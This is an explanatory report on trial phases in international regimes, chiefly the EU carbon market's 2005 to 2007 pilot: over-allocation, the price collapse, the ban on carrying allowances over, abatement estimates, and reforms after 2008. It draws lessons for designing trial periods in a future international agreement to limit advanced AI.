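# What pilot phases in past international regimes teach about trialing AI agreements

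## What a pilot phase is and how a temporary rule becomes permanent

A pilot phase, or trial period, is a limited time in which parties apply a rule to learn from it before a binding phase, when the full obligations apply and breaches have consequences. Governments have run such trials mainly in emissions trading and climate cooperation, with some similar arrangements in arms control and trade. Proposals for an international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same design problem. No government has ever operated such an agreement, so its drafters would have to guess at much of what makes it work.

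Besides informing its organisers, a trial changes the conditions under which negotiators later write the binding rule. While it runs, officials settle into routines, firms build up records that later serve as the starting point for their limits, and some participants begin to earn money from the arrangement. The same trial can leave a government with a working registry and trained inspectors, and also with a lobby for weak limits. The history of these trials repeatedly raises the question of how much of a weak first version survives, and why.

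### Trials and their near relatives

The most exact definition of a pilot comes from emissions trading. *Emissions trading in practice* (PMR and ICAP, 2021), a handbook from a World Bank partnership and a forum of governments with carbon markets, defines a pilot as a mandatory system that exists for testing and learning, has a clear end date, and comes with a warning from the regulator that it may change considerably afterwards. International trials are often looser because states can seldom compel one another to join. A voluntary trial still counts as a pilot if it has an end and a binding rule is expected to follow.

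In a gradual phase-in, by contrast, the government has the final design in mind from the start and introduces it in steps. California opened its carbon market this way, with a practice auction but no formal trial, and brought in some sectors later than others. Companies that sign a voluntary code promise to do more than the law requires, but nobody has committed to replacing the code with a binding rule.

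Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it formally enters into force. They apply the finished text while waiting for ratifications, not for evidence. Governments applied the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, provisionally for 47 years.

### What a trial can test

Compliance may be hard to measure. Carbon markets depend on monitoring, reporting and verification, in which a plant measures its emissions, reports the figure, and has someone else check it. Korea practiced this from 2012 with its Target Management System, which required the companies due to enter its carbon market to report emissions and meet individual targets. The government later used the records as a basis for setting limits.

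Behaviour is harder to test, because a participant with nothing to lose has little reason to act as it would under the real rule. Mexico's pilot market, which opened in January 2020, covered about 300 entities responsible for roughly 40 percent of national emissions. By law it was to have "no economic impact" on them. Yet an entity that failed to hand in enough permits would lose the right to carry unused ones forward within the pilot, and would receive two fewer permits in the later binding market for each one missing. Regulators can learn from such a design whether companies file their reports, but much less about whether a steelmaker would replace a furnace. PMR and ICAP acknowledge that pilots rarely last long enough, or demand enough, to prompt large investments.

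A pilot can also test institutions, meaning the registry that records who holds what, the people who check the reports, and the existing laws that may conflict with the scheme. Trials are good at exposing faults in these because officials have to run the real systems, which they don't do in a simulation. How long a pilot should last also depends on its purpose. A year may be enough to collect data, while building capacity and testing systems can take several. Clean reports during a pilot are not evidence that companies will stay honest once they have to pay for every tonne.

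### Cap and trade with two plants

Most of the trials on record concern carbon markets, whose basic terms are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose a country has two plants that each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The government sets a cap, a limit on total emissions, of 160 tonnes. It issues 160 allowances, each a tradable permit to emit one tonne, and gives 80 to each plant. At the end of the year, each plant must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emitted.

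Suppose plant A can cut emissions for €10 a tonne and plant B for €50, and each must cut 20 tonnes. Without trade, they spend €1,200 in total. With trade, A can cut all 40 tonnes for €400 and sell its 20 spare allowances to B for, say, €30 each. B then pays €600 instead of €1,000, and A makes €200 after paying for its cuts. Emissions are 160 tonnes either way, but the cuts cost €400 instead of €1,200.

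Free allocation means giving firms allowances without charge. If the government had auctioned the allowances at €30 instead, the cap would have been just as tight, but each plant would have paid €2,400 for the 80 allowances it got for free. If the government had misjudged the plants' needs and issued 210 allowances, neither plant would have had to cut emissions and the price would have fallen towards zero. This is called over-allocation, and it brought down the price in the EU carbon market's trial period.

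Banking means keeping allowances for use in a later period. It smooths prices over time, but at the end of a trial it can carry a lenient pilot's surplus into the binding phase. A separation rule prevents this by not letting anything earned or owed in the trial carry over. Mexico's two-for-one deduction departs from strict separation. PMR and ICAP warn that a ban on carrying allowances forward makes a price crash at the end of the pilot more likely, and that a crash may reduce public support for the scheme.

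A baseline is the level from which governments count a limit or a reduction, here the 100 tonnes that each plant used to emit. Firms have an interest in a high baseline and in acting before the count begins. In New Zealand, for example, landowners cleared more forest once they knew that clearing would bring a carbon liability from 1 January 2008. A minority of systems, called baseline-and-credit systems, have no overall cap and use only baselines. A plant that emits less than its baseline earns credits and sells them to plants that emit more than theirs.

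Now suppose B pays a landfill outside the scheme to capture gas equal to 20 tonnes, and uses the resulting certificates, called offset credits, in place of its own reductions. The two plants may then emit 180 tonnes between them, and the atmosphere is no worse off provided the landfill would not have captured the gas anyway. This condition, called additionality, is difficult to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment.

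### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when an early design choice survives, whatever its merits, because changing it has become costly or politically blocked. In the two-plant example, each plant receives free allowances worth €2,400 a year. If the government proposes to auction them, both plants know exactly what they will lose, while the benefit to the public is spread thinly over everyone. So the plants form an association, hire people who understand the rules, and answer every consultation. Traders and consultants who earn their living from the market also have reason to keep it going.

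Meanwhile, plant B borrows money for a new furnace, assuming the free allowances will continue. Withdrawing them would then threaten the loan and the jobs that depend on it, and B could reasonably complain that the government had changed the terms halfway.

To keep a temporary rule alive in a parliament, its beneficiaries need enough allies to block a majority, but in a treaty one friendly government may be enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how an AI treaty might end, cites the Vienna Convention's default that, unless a treaty has its own terms for ending, the parties can end it only if all of them consent, with narrow exceptions. If the drafters of a trial treaty forgot to include an end date, the treaty would therefore continue for as long as one party that benefited from it withheld consent.

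Exclusions can also become hard to reverse. PMR and ICAP cite New Zealand's farmers, who found it easier to keep resisting entry to the carbon market because their sector started outside it. A lenient cap in a pilot similarly creates an expectation that later caps will be lenient.

### What the research on policy feedback has found

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways an existing policy shapes later politics. As E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935, "new policies create a new politics." Jordan and Moore point out in *Durable by Design?* (2020) that much of the later research dealt with pensions and other welfare programmes, which give concentrated benefits to people who then defend them. Climate rules often impose concentrated costs for a benefit that everyone shares, so they are more likely to create opponents. Australia adopted a carbon price in 2011 and repealed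 it in 2014. A trial that only imposes costs may end before it can entrench anything.

*The political effects of climate policy* (Moore 2018) traces the EU's carbon market from 1998 to 2018 through documents and interviews, and distinguishes the policy's goals, its instrument (cap and trade), and its settings, such as the size of the cap or the share of free allowances. The instrument became secure soon after adoption. Free allocation also proved very hard to cut. The European Commission's environment officials repeatedly tried to reduce it, but energy-intensive industries, which had formed an alliance between 2002 and 2005, fended them off with the help of friendly governments. Exemptions that governments had agreed for a limited period in 2009 were extended again and again as side payments in larger bargains. Firms and associations from the sectors under the cap made up 81 percent of participants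 in the EU's consultations.

Those industries fought for free allowances but did not support cap and trade itself, and they lobbied unsuccessfully at the same time to replace it with a baseline-and-credit scheme.

Feedback can also weaken a rule. At first, each EU government drew up its own plan for how many allowances its plants would receive. Governments became so frustrated with this process that they let the EU take it over, and no other part of the system was abandoned as completely. A simple theory of lock-in would have predicted that the arrangement would last, since governments held the power and firms could press for generous treatment at home. The economy was growing at the time, so Moore attributes the change to the design itself and not to an outside shock. Later, dissatisfaction with low allowance prices similarly built support for taking allowances off the market, which served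 the goal of lower emissions.

All this comes from one market, so it cannot show how often each kind of feedback prevails, but it is evidence against the idea that first versions simply freeze. In *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, a GOVTRAN post about their book, Jordan and Moore describe "more or less constant changes" in the EU's emissions trading rules. Only particular provisions seem to get locked in, especially those that give somebody an asset.

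### The case for trials

Early rules can become permanent, but the best reason not to wait for the right one is that the parties often cannot know in advance what it is. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) compares some agreements to experience goods, whose quality buyers discover only by using them. Suppose two governments each expect to gain 10 a year from a treaty on average, but one will in fact gain 25 and the other will lose 5, and neither knows which it will be. Under a permanent treaty, the unlucky one will want to cheat or leave, and a cautious government may not sign at all. If the treaty lasts five years and the parties then renegotiate, the worst that either risks is five bad years, which makes their promises easier to believe.

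Koremenos set out the formal model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In the model, states have more reason to limit an agreement's term and renegotiate when they are more uncertain about how the gains will be divided. They have less reason when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little from a few years' experience and renegotiating is worth less to them. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos added that fixed terms should become more common as states grow more averse to risk, and rarer as the cost of renegotiation rises. Both predictions held in a random sample of treaties.

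The exporting countries that joined the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 had to divide up export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. A fixed term made agreement possible. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over the period.

The coffee agreement was short, but it bound its members from the first day, so it is evidence for end dates but not for lenient obligations. Brazil also lost some of its share, although the account of lock-in would lead one to expect a beneficiary to keep its position. A plausible reason is that Brazil could not protect its old share by refusing to agree, because refusal would have left no quotas at all.

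A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it, so anyone who would prefer no rule need only wait. Under automatic tightening, the rule instead becomes stricter on a set date or event unless the parties agree otherwise, so those who like the weak version have to persuade the rest to keep it. Finke sees a further problem with expiry for AI rules such as a compute threshold, which is a limit or reporting trigger based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Developers who feel sure the threshold will lapse can spend the last months preparing to scale up, and everyone with a stake in renewal knows when to lobby.

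In a 2020 Boston Review essay, Charles Sabel and David Victor propose largely dropping the distinction between trial and rule. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer. Its founders started from a thin consensus that ozone loss had to stop and that halving the most widely used substances by 1998 would be a first step. They did not know how great the danger was or which substitutes would work. Committees of industry, academics and regulators then worked through the problem sector by sector, running pilot projects and comparing results. Every few years the parties revised the schedule, tightening it or, where substitutes were slow to appear, granting exemptions or later deadlines.

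A "penalty default", a background threat that makes obstruction riskier than joining in, gave the process direction. Firms that lagged behind faced exclusion from the market, and governments that undermined the treaty faced threats of trade sanctions. Montreal also had favorable conditions. DuPont, the most visible producer, made most of its money from other chemicals and stood to profit from the substitutes, and rich countries paid essentially all of the developing countries' costs. Sabel and Victor themselves judge that the upheaval was much smaller than deep cuts in carbon would bring. Without a credible threat, insiders can use each regular revision to protect themselves, much as European heavy industry did with free allocation.

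Koremenos's argument and Sabel and Victor's both depend on the parties being able to interpret the results. In carbon markets this is often difficult because data are limited, and the economy and other policies affect emissions at the same time as the cap. PMR and ICAP propose collecting data before the scheme begins and publishing it where possible, so that outsiders can check what the trial changed.

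## The EU carbon market's trial period, 2005 to 2007

The EU Emissions Trading System opened on 1 January 2005 as the first carbon market to cover more than one country. Its first three years were a mandatory trial with a fixed end date. Its designers did not expect emissions to fall much. The price of an allowance unexpectedly fell to zero, partly because of a clause they had written to protect the binding phase.

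### Why Europe held a rehearsal

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, the 15 countries then in the EU had to cut their emissions in 2008 to 2012 to 8 percent below the 1990 level. In March 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, warned that emissions would instead rise by 6 to 8 percent without new measures, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission proposes a list of target measures* (2000).

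*The European Carbon Market in Action* (Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis, 2008) traces the EU carbon market to two failures. The first was a carbon tax, which the Commission proposed in 1992 and withdrew in 1997 after some governments defended their control over taxation and the main industry lobby campaigned against it. The second was at Kyoto, where EU negotiators opposed emissions trading and the United States insisted on it. Within six months of Kyoto, new leadership at the Commission had taken up emissions trading.

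In Europe, only Britain and Denmark had tried emissions trading, both on a small scale, while the United States had traded sulphur dioxide permits under a single federal law since 1995. If the EU had opened its market in 2008, it would have been learning to run it while its treaty obligations already applied. The Commission's 2000 discussion paper on emissions trading had a section on "learning by doing", and the European Parliament, in its resolution *Air pollution, greenhouse gas emissions* (2000), asked for a system by 2005 to prepare for international trading from 2008.

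The trial also helped to get the law passed. Convery and colleagues attribute the quick agreement partly to the split between a pilot and a "Kyoto" phase, and partly to free allowances, which satisfied most industrial emitters.

### Three years to build a market

In September 2001, an editorial in a carbon-market newsletter called a Europe-wide scheme by 2005 "a low-probability scenario". The Commission published its proposal the next month. The member governments and the Parliament agreed on the text in July 2003, and the directive, a law that each member state must write into its own legislation, followed in October. Governments had until the end of 2003 to pass their own rules and until the end of March 2004 to submit plans for distributing allowances. In May 2004 ten more countries, most of them in eastern Europe, joined the EU and with it the market.

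Only five governments submitted their plans on time. The Commission approved the last one, from Greece, in June 2005, almost six months into the trial. Ellerman and Joskow (2008) record in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* that only Denmark had a working registry on the opening day. Poland's opened a year and a half later. By comparison, the American sulphur dioxide market started more than four years after Congress passed the law, which set the cap and most of the allocations.

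The market covered about 12,000 plants: power stations, refineries, steelworks, cement kilns, glass and paper factories, and any other site with a large enough boiler. Together they produced about half of the EU's carbon dioxide. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), each operator had to submit a verified emissions report by the end of March each year and hand in enough allowances to cover those emissions by the end of April. Governments published the names of operators that handed in too few and fined them €40 for each tonne not covered, which rose to €100 in 2008. Operators that were fined still had to hand in the missing allowances the following year.

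In this respect the European trial was much more demanding than Mexico's later pilot. European firms traded allowances for real money from the first month, so the trial could also test how they behaved when emitting had a price.

### A cap added up from 25 national plans

Each EU government drew up a national allocation plan stating how many allowances it would issue and which plants would get them. The Commission could reject a plan that broke the directive's criteria. The EU-wide cap was the sum of the 25 national totals, about 6.55 billion allowances for the three years. Governments had to give away at least 95 percent of the allowances, and they auctioned only 0.13 percent.

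To decide how many allowances a cement works needed, officials had to know how much it had been emitting. National statistics covered whole economies and nobody had kept figures for the plants in the scheme, so officials asked the companies. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, describe the exercise as largely voluntary and very rushed. Firms knew that their free allowances would depend on the figures they submitted, so they had good reason to choose the higher figure whenever there was doubt. Officials compared the submissions with other records, and companies did not want competitors' inflated claims to succeed, but the figures were not verified as strictly as emissions later were.

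Governments then added their own estimates of growth up to 2007, and they too had reason to be generous. If a government issued a million more allowances than its plants needed, its own firms would receive an asset worth more than €20 million at late-2005 prices. The extra supply would lower the price a little, but that effect would be spread over 25 countries. A strict government would face immediate complaints from firms whose rivals across the border had received more. Firms complained even though, as Ellerman and Joskow point out, such differences mostly changed a plant's profits and not the cost of making one more tonne of steel.

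The main check on government leniency was missing from 2005 to 2007 because Kyoto targets did not apply until 2008. From then on, a government that was lenient towards its power stations would have to make up the difference elsewhere, for example in transport or heating, to meet its target. Most of the new eastern members were already so far below their Kyoto limits that even the later target hardly constrained them.

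The Commission told governments to issue no more allowances than the lower of their plants' expected emissions and a level compatible with reaching the Kyoto target, and it cut the submitted plans by 290 million allowances in total. Even so, Ellerman and Joskow put the intended reduction in emissions at one or two percent at most. Weather, economic growth and fuel prices can move emissions by 5 to 10 percent. If a government expects emissions of 100 and issues 98 allowances, a mild winter that brings emissions down to 95 turns the planned shortage into a surplus. So even with honest forecasts, a cap this close to expected emissions had a high chance of not limiting emissions at all.

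Many western European governments placed the expected shortage of allowances on their power companies, which could switch from coal to gas at short notice and, unlike steel and cement makers, did not face competitors outside Europe. As a result, the main buyers in the new market were all power companies.

### From €30 to nothing

Analysts expected a price of €8 to €12 a tonne, and trading began near the bottom of that range. The price passed €20 within about six months and was around €30 in April 2006.

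At the time, traders attributed the rise in allowance prices to a cold end to the winter, a dry summer in southern Europe that reduced hydropower, and expensive gas that made power companies burn more coal. These factors were real, but Ellerman and Joskow add, in hindsight, that buyers were active in the market and many potential sellers were not. Western power companies needed allowances for their current emissions and for electricity they had already sold for future delivery. The firms with allowances to spare were often small and had never traded, or were in eastern European countries whose registries did not work yet, and nothing forced them to sell.

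The price of an EU carbon allowance fell by more than half in the week of 24 April 2006, as governments began to report how much their plants had emitted in 2005. On 21 April a newsletter for carbon traders had run a guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low", and on Monday 24 April an allowance for immediate delivery closed at €29.20. The next day the Netherlands announced that its plants had emitted 7 percent less than their allowances covered, the Czech Republic announced a 15 percent surplus on the same measure, and the price fell by about a tenth. Belgium's Walloon region and France then reported surpluses too, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday the price was €13.35. The Commission did not publish the full figures until 15 May.

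IEMA (2006), a British body for environmental professionals, quoted Zapfel, a Commission official, as saying that the market's learning-by-doing character had been "a bit forgotten" since the scheme started.

The price held at around €15 during the summer, began to slide in September 2006, and was practically zero by March 2007, when plants still had nine months of emissions to cover. Firms could already buy allowances for 2008, the first year of the binding phase. The price of those allowances had also dropped in April 2006, by about a third, but it then stayed near €20. For most of 2007, the right to emit a tonne in December 2007 therefore cost almost nothing, while waiting a month to emit it cost about €20.

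Anyone could have added up the allowances in the national plans by the middle of 2005, but traders had no reliable emissions figures to compare with that total until April 2006. By then, 16 months of the 36-month trial had passed, so mistaken guesses about emissions had gone uncorrected for almost half the period. The price of American sulphur dioxide permits had also fallen by about half after the first emissions reports in 1995, but more slowly. American plants reported every quarter and could keep unused permits for later years. Ellerman and Joskow argue that quarterly reports would have made the European price correction earlier and smaller.

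Few officials had thought through how free allowances would affect electricity prices. Power companies received most of their allowances free, yet they raised wholesale prices as though they had paid for them. This made sense for the companies, because using a €20 allowance to burn coal meant giving up the €20 they could have sold it for. Researchers at the Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands estimated that generators in four countries passed on 40 to 70 percent of the allowance cost between January and July 2005. Much of the later rise in electricity prices was due to gas prices, and many households paid regulated tariffs that did not move with the wholesale market. But the windfall profits became a scandal and strengthened the case for auctioning allowances.

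Meanwhile, the trading system worked. Trading grew from about 10 million allowances a month in early 2005 to about 100 million in early 2007. Five exchanges were open by June 2005, none of them set up by a government. Drax, Britain's largest coal-fired power station, emitted 6.2 million tonnes more in 2005 than its allocation covered, and it covered the excess with allowances from Britain and more than a dozen other countries. Ellerman and Joskow judge the trial by its purpose, which was to have a working trading system before 2008, and conclude that it performed surprisingly well. The evidence supports them on that narrow question.

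### Allowances against verified emissions

Ellerman and Joskow took the figures below, in millions of allowances or tonnes, from the EU's central transaction log. The last row is calculated from their numbers.

| | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances issued to plants | 2,091 | 2,067 |
| Verified emissions | 2,010 | 2,028 |
| Surplus in plants' accounts | 81 | 39 |
| One third of the three-year total | 2,183 | 2,183 |
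| Surplus if reserves count | 173 | 155 |

The two surplus figures differ because governments held back some allowances for auctions and new plants. Most of these were due to reach the market before the end of 2007, so the larger surplus, 7 to 8 percent of the cap, better explains why the price fell to zero.

The averages hide large differences between countries. In 2005 Lithuania issued its plants 13.5 million allowances for 6.6 million tonnes of emissions, and Poland had a surplus of about 30 million allowances. British plants emitted 36 million tonnes more than their allocation. Kettner, Köppl and colleagues (2007), in *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, found that only six of the 24 countries with data received fewer allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. They avoided the word "over-allocation" because part of a surplus may come from plants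 that cut their emissions.

The verified emissions figures were probably the most useful product of the trial. Before 2006 the EU had only firms' own reports, made when free allowances were at stake. Afterwards it had verified figures for some 10,000 plants, and the Commission relied on them when it set national allowance totals for 2008 to 2012.

### The price of a permit that expires

The price fell to zero, rather than just to a low level, because allowances from the trial were valid only for emissions up to the end of 2007. Their value therefore depended entirely on whether the plants as a group would run short before then.

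The following example is illustrative. Suppose a company is one allowance short for 2007. It pays the €40 penalty and still owes an allowance, which it must now take from its supply for the binding phase at, say, €20. Being short thus costs it €60. If the market as a whole ends with too few allowances, a spare one is worth up to €60, since that is what it saves the buyer. If the market ends with too many, a spare one is worth nothing. Before the outcome is known, a trader who ignores interest and does not mind risk would pay

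price = chance of a shortage × (€40 + €20).

| Chance of a shortage | Price of a trial allowance |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | €30 |
| 25 percent | €15 |
| 5 percent | €3 |
| 0 | €0 |

Between the first row and the second, the cap and emissions stay the same, and the price halves only because traders have revised their estimate of the odds of a shortage. Something similar probably happened in the last week of April 2006. The slow decline that followed also makes sense, because a hard winter or a jump in the gas price could still have created a shortage, but this became less likely each month.

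The example is simplified. In a real shortage, some companies would cut emissions for less than €60 a tonne, so the price would usually stay below that figure, and nobody knows what odds traders had in mind. But whatever the numbers, as the end date approaches, the price of a permit that expires can only move towards zero or towards the full cost of not having enough permits.

### The ban on carrying allowances over

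Firms could freely save allowances for later years of the trial. They could also borrow from the year ahead, because each year's allowances arrived in February, two months before firms had to hand in allowances for the previous year's emissions. They could not save or borrow allowances between 2007, the trial's last year, and 2008.

The directive let governments choose whether to replace unused trial allowances with new ones for the next period, though it required them to do so after every later period. The recitals of *Directive 2003/87/EC*, which give its reasons, mention a middle option in which a government would replace only allowances that matched real emission cuts on its own territory. In the end, no allowances carried over from the trial to the second period.

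Companies could not save trial allowances for use after 2007 because that would have made it harder for countries to meet their Kyoto limits. From 2008, every tonne a European plant emitted would count against its country's limit. If a company saved an allowance in 2006 and used it in 2009, the extra tonne in 2009 would count but the tonne saved in 2006 would not, so the government would have to find a reduction elsewhere. The ban on borrowing also protected the binding phase, since companies that emitted too much during the trial could not cover the gap with their 2008 allowances. Ellerman and Joskow call the motive "understandable".

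They nevertheless list the ban among the trial's major design flaws. Without it, nobody would have sold a 2007 allowance for a few cents, because the holder could have kept it and used it a few months later in place of one costing €20. Trading would have brought the prices of the two kinds of allowance together, so even the last row of the illustrative table would read about €20. The ban also made prices swing more as they fell. In the second quarter of 2006, the annualized volatility of trial allowances was 161 percent, against 91 percent for those valid from 2008. During most of 2007, a company that cut its emissions earned almost nothing for doing so.

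Prices from 2008 on, when firms could save allowances for the following period, support this criticism. *Europe's Emissions Trading System* (Cooper 2010), a skeptical review by a Harvard economist, reports that the price fell from €29 in July 2008 to €8 in February 2009 as the financial crisis cut industrial output, then recovered to between €12 and €14 by the end of 2009. The recession reduced the need for allowances, but they kept much of their value because firms could still use them later.

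But the ban on carrying allowances over also had a large benefit. For the 25 trial countries, the cap for 2008 to 2012 was about 132 million tonnes a year below the same plants' 2005 emissions, or about 660 million tonnes over five years. Counting reserves, the surplus from 2005 and 2006 alone was about 328 million allowances. If firms had been able to carry these over, they could have cancelled about half of that reduction. Governments would then have had to meet their Kyoto obligations partly by other means or miss them, and the effects of the trial's lenient caps would have lasted for years. Instead, the surplus expired on a fixed date, and no firm had a legal claim to compensation. A later surplus, built up under rules that allowed banking, was much harder to remove.

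The EU protected the integrity of the binding phase by sacrificing the credibility of the trial price. That was a reasonable choice if the main purpose of the trial was to build registries and collect data, as its designers said, but it hurt firms that had believed in the price and invested accordingly. The half-measure in the recitals would have treated these firms more fairly, but to apply it, a government would have had to know which allowances were left over because a plant had cut its emissions and which because officials had issued too many. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the surplus came from each.

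### How much did emissions fall?

If a country issues 110 allowances and its plants emit 95 tonnes, the surplus is 15 allowances. If the plants would have emitted 100 tonnes without the market, the government over-allocated by 10 allowances and the plants cut 5 tonnes, which economists call abatement. If they would have emitted 105, over-allocation was 5 and abatement was 10. Anyone can look up the allowances issued and the tonnes emitted, but emissions without the market have to be estimated, and every study of the trial depends on its method of estimating them.

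Ellerman and Buchner estimated over-allocation separately, by looking at how each country's surplus was spread over its plants. In any working market some plants have allowances to spare and others need more, because their costs and luck differ. When almost every plant in a country has a surplus, generous allocation is the more likely explanation. They divided each country's net surplus by the combined surplus of the plants that had one. This ratio is 1 if no plant is short and close to 0 if surpluses and shortages balance. For countries with a net shortage, they divided the net shortage by the combined shortage of the plants that were short and gave the result a minus sign. Lithuania, where only three plants were short, scored 1.0, and Britain scored −0.72. With a cut-off at 0.6, countries holding 71 percent of the allowances showed no clear sign of over-allocation. The others had a combined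 surplus of about 100 million allowances, which they took as an upper estimate of over-allocation in 2005. They acknowledge that the cut-off is a judgment, and the figure leaves out the reserves.

One estimate of abatement starts from the emissions that firms reported for the years around 2002, about 2.08 billion tonnes. By 2005 economic output had grown by almost 6 percent, and the long decline in emissions per unit of output had slowed after 2000. On this basis, emissions would have risen by 1 to 2 percent a year without the market, reaching 2.14 to 2.21 billion tonnes in 2005. Verified emissions that year were 2.01 billion tonnes, which is 130 to 200 million tonnes lower.

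The starting figure is the weak point, because firms had reason to exaggerate it. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the whole reduction would vanish if the exaggeration were 5 percent in western Europe and 12 percent in the east. They thought both figures were too high to be plausible as averages, and estimated a reduction of 50 to 200 million tonnes for 2005. In later work that also covered 2006, they narrowed this to between 50 and 100 million tonnes a year, or 2 to 5 percent of emissions.

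A simulation of the European power system by Delarue and colleagues, which Ellerman and Joskow cite, avoids the suspect baseline. It uses the actual fuel prices and electricity demand of those years to compare how power companies would have run their plants with and without a carbon price. It estimates that the carbon price cut emissions by 88 million tonnes in 2005 and 59 million in 2006, with the largest cuts in Germany, where gas replaced some coal and cleaner power came in from neighboring countries. The smaller reduction in 2006 is what one would expect if companies were responding to the carbon price, which halved that spring. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is stronger evidence than either estimate alone.

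Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, covered all three years. They fitted a dynamic panel model to historical industrial emissions. This statistical method follows many countries over time and lets each year's emissions depend partly on the year before. They used the model to project what each country would have emitted without the market, then compared the projection with allocations and verified emissions. They found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and abatement of 247 million tonnes.

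They also found 73 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the level the model predicted without a market. They suggest that uncertainty about the future rules may have been one cause. A company that expects its next free allocation to depend on its current emissions has a reason not to cut them. If that happened, the trial weakened the behavior it was supposed to test, because participants knew officials were collecting data for the binding phase. After subtracting the inflation, the net reduction was about 174 million tonnes over three years, or roughly 3 percent.

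That result is less certain than its precision suggests. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, 2009), an earlier version of the same study, used the same type of model and estimated over-allocation of 376 million tonnes, abatement of 107 million and inflation of 119 million, a slight net increase in emissions of 12 million tonnes. The published figures replace these, but the net effect changed sign between versions, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the details of the model.

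Researchers have since gained access to records for individual plants, so they can compare combustion plants just above the law's 20-megawatt threshold with similar ones just below it, which the law did not cover. Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The Effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on Emissions*, review these studies and conclude that the reductions during the trial were very modest. One study found no reduction in Lithuania between 2005 and 2010. For industrial plants in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway, Bogachev and Venmans estimate reductions of 12 percent for 2008 to 2012, 18 percent for 2013 to 2020 and 41 percent for 2021 to 2023, in addition to any achieved during the trial. They attribute the weak start to the newness of the scheme, over-allocation and the ban on banking.

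The plant-level studies and the estimates of 50 to 100 million tonnes a year mostly cover different companies, which may explain why they appear to conflict. Comparisons around the size threshold cover fairly small industrial plants, many of which had more allowances than they needed. The simulated savings came from large power stations, which were short of allowances and could switch from coal to gas as soon as the price made it worthwhile. Power companies may well have cut emissions noticeably in 2005 and 2006 while most factories did nothing. Neither group had much reason to invest in cleaner equipment that would take years to pay for itself, because the allowances it saved would expire in 2007 and nobody yet knew how governments would distribute the next ones.

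## What the EU carbon market fixed after its trial and what it kept

When the EU's trial ended in December 2007, its surplus allowances expired, but most of its rules stayed in the directive. Governments still decided how many allowances to issue and gave nearly all of them away. By 2013 the EU had taken over the cap and made most power companies buy their allowances. Manufacturers kept getting theirs free, and in December 2026 the European Parliament and the governments were negotiating how much longer they would.

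### Smaller caps for 2008 to 2012

Governments began sending the Commission their second round of allocation plans in mid-2006, soon after the first verified emissions figures had halved the allowance price. The 27 member states, including Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, asked for about 2,325 million allowances a year, slightly more than they had issued during the trial. The Commission approved about 2,083 million, 10.4 percent less than they had requested.

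The Commission could now start from each country's verified emissions in 2005. It multiplied them by the economic growth it expected up to 2010 and by the expected fall in emissions per unit of output, then added an amount for newly covered plants. If a country's plants had emitted 100 million tonnes, and its economy was expected to grow by 20 percent and its emissions per unit of output to fall by 15 percent, the result was 100 × 1.20 × 0.85, or 102 million tonnes. The Commission would then cut a request for 130 million allowances by 28 million.

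The Commission left Britain's total as it was and cut Germany's by 6 percent. Poland had asked for 284.6 million allowances a year and got 208.5 million. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania each got about half of what they had requested. The countries with the largest surpluses during the trial faced some of the deepest cuts.

Poland, Estonia and most of the other eastern members sued the Commission. They argued that the directive left the total number of allowances to governments and that the Commission had replaced their forecasts with its own. In September 2009 the EU's Court of First Instance agreed with Poland and Estonia. It held that the Commission could reject a plan that broke the directive's criteria, but could not impose its own data and ceiling. The Commission appealed and lost in March 2012.

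The ruling changed little in practice. In December 2009 the Commission rejected both plans again on other grounds, and in April 2010 it approved a Polish plan with the same total of 208.5 million allowances. By then the recession had reduced the need for allowances anyway. But the case exposed a gap in the trial's design. Although the trial had produced good data, the directive had never clearly given anyone the power to use it to set national totals.

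Governments had already closed this gap for the future. In April 2009, five months before the first ruling, they and the Parliament replaced the national plans with a single EU-wide cap from 2013. It started at about 2.08 billion allowances and shrank every year by 1.74 percent of the 2008 to 2012 average, with no end date and no need for a new vote. This automatic tightening lasted, and legislators sped it up to 2.2 percent from 2021 and 4.3 percent from 2024, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing it for the first time, to 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036.

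### How power companies profited from free allowances

During the trial, companies made windfall profits by charging customers for allowances they had received for free. For example, a coal plant might burn €30 of fuel to produce a megawatt-hour of electricity and emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If an allowance costs €20, each megawatt-hour uses up allowances that the company could have sold for €18, so it will run the plant only if electricity sells for at least €48.

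In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. When this coal plant sets the price, electricity rises from €30 to €48. The company's fuel bill hasn't changed and it got its allowances free, so it earns an extra €18 on every megawatt-hour. The owner of a nuclear plant, which never needed allowances, also earns the extra €18.

If the government auctions the allowances instead, the coal company pays €18 for what it used to get free. Its calculation about when to run the plant doesn't change, so consumers still pay €48 for electricity. The coal plant's windfall goes to the government, while the nuclear plant keeps its gain.

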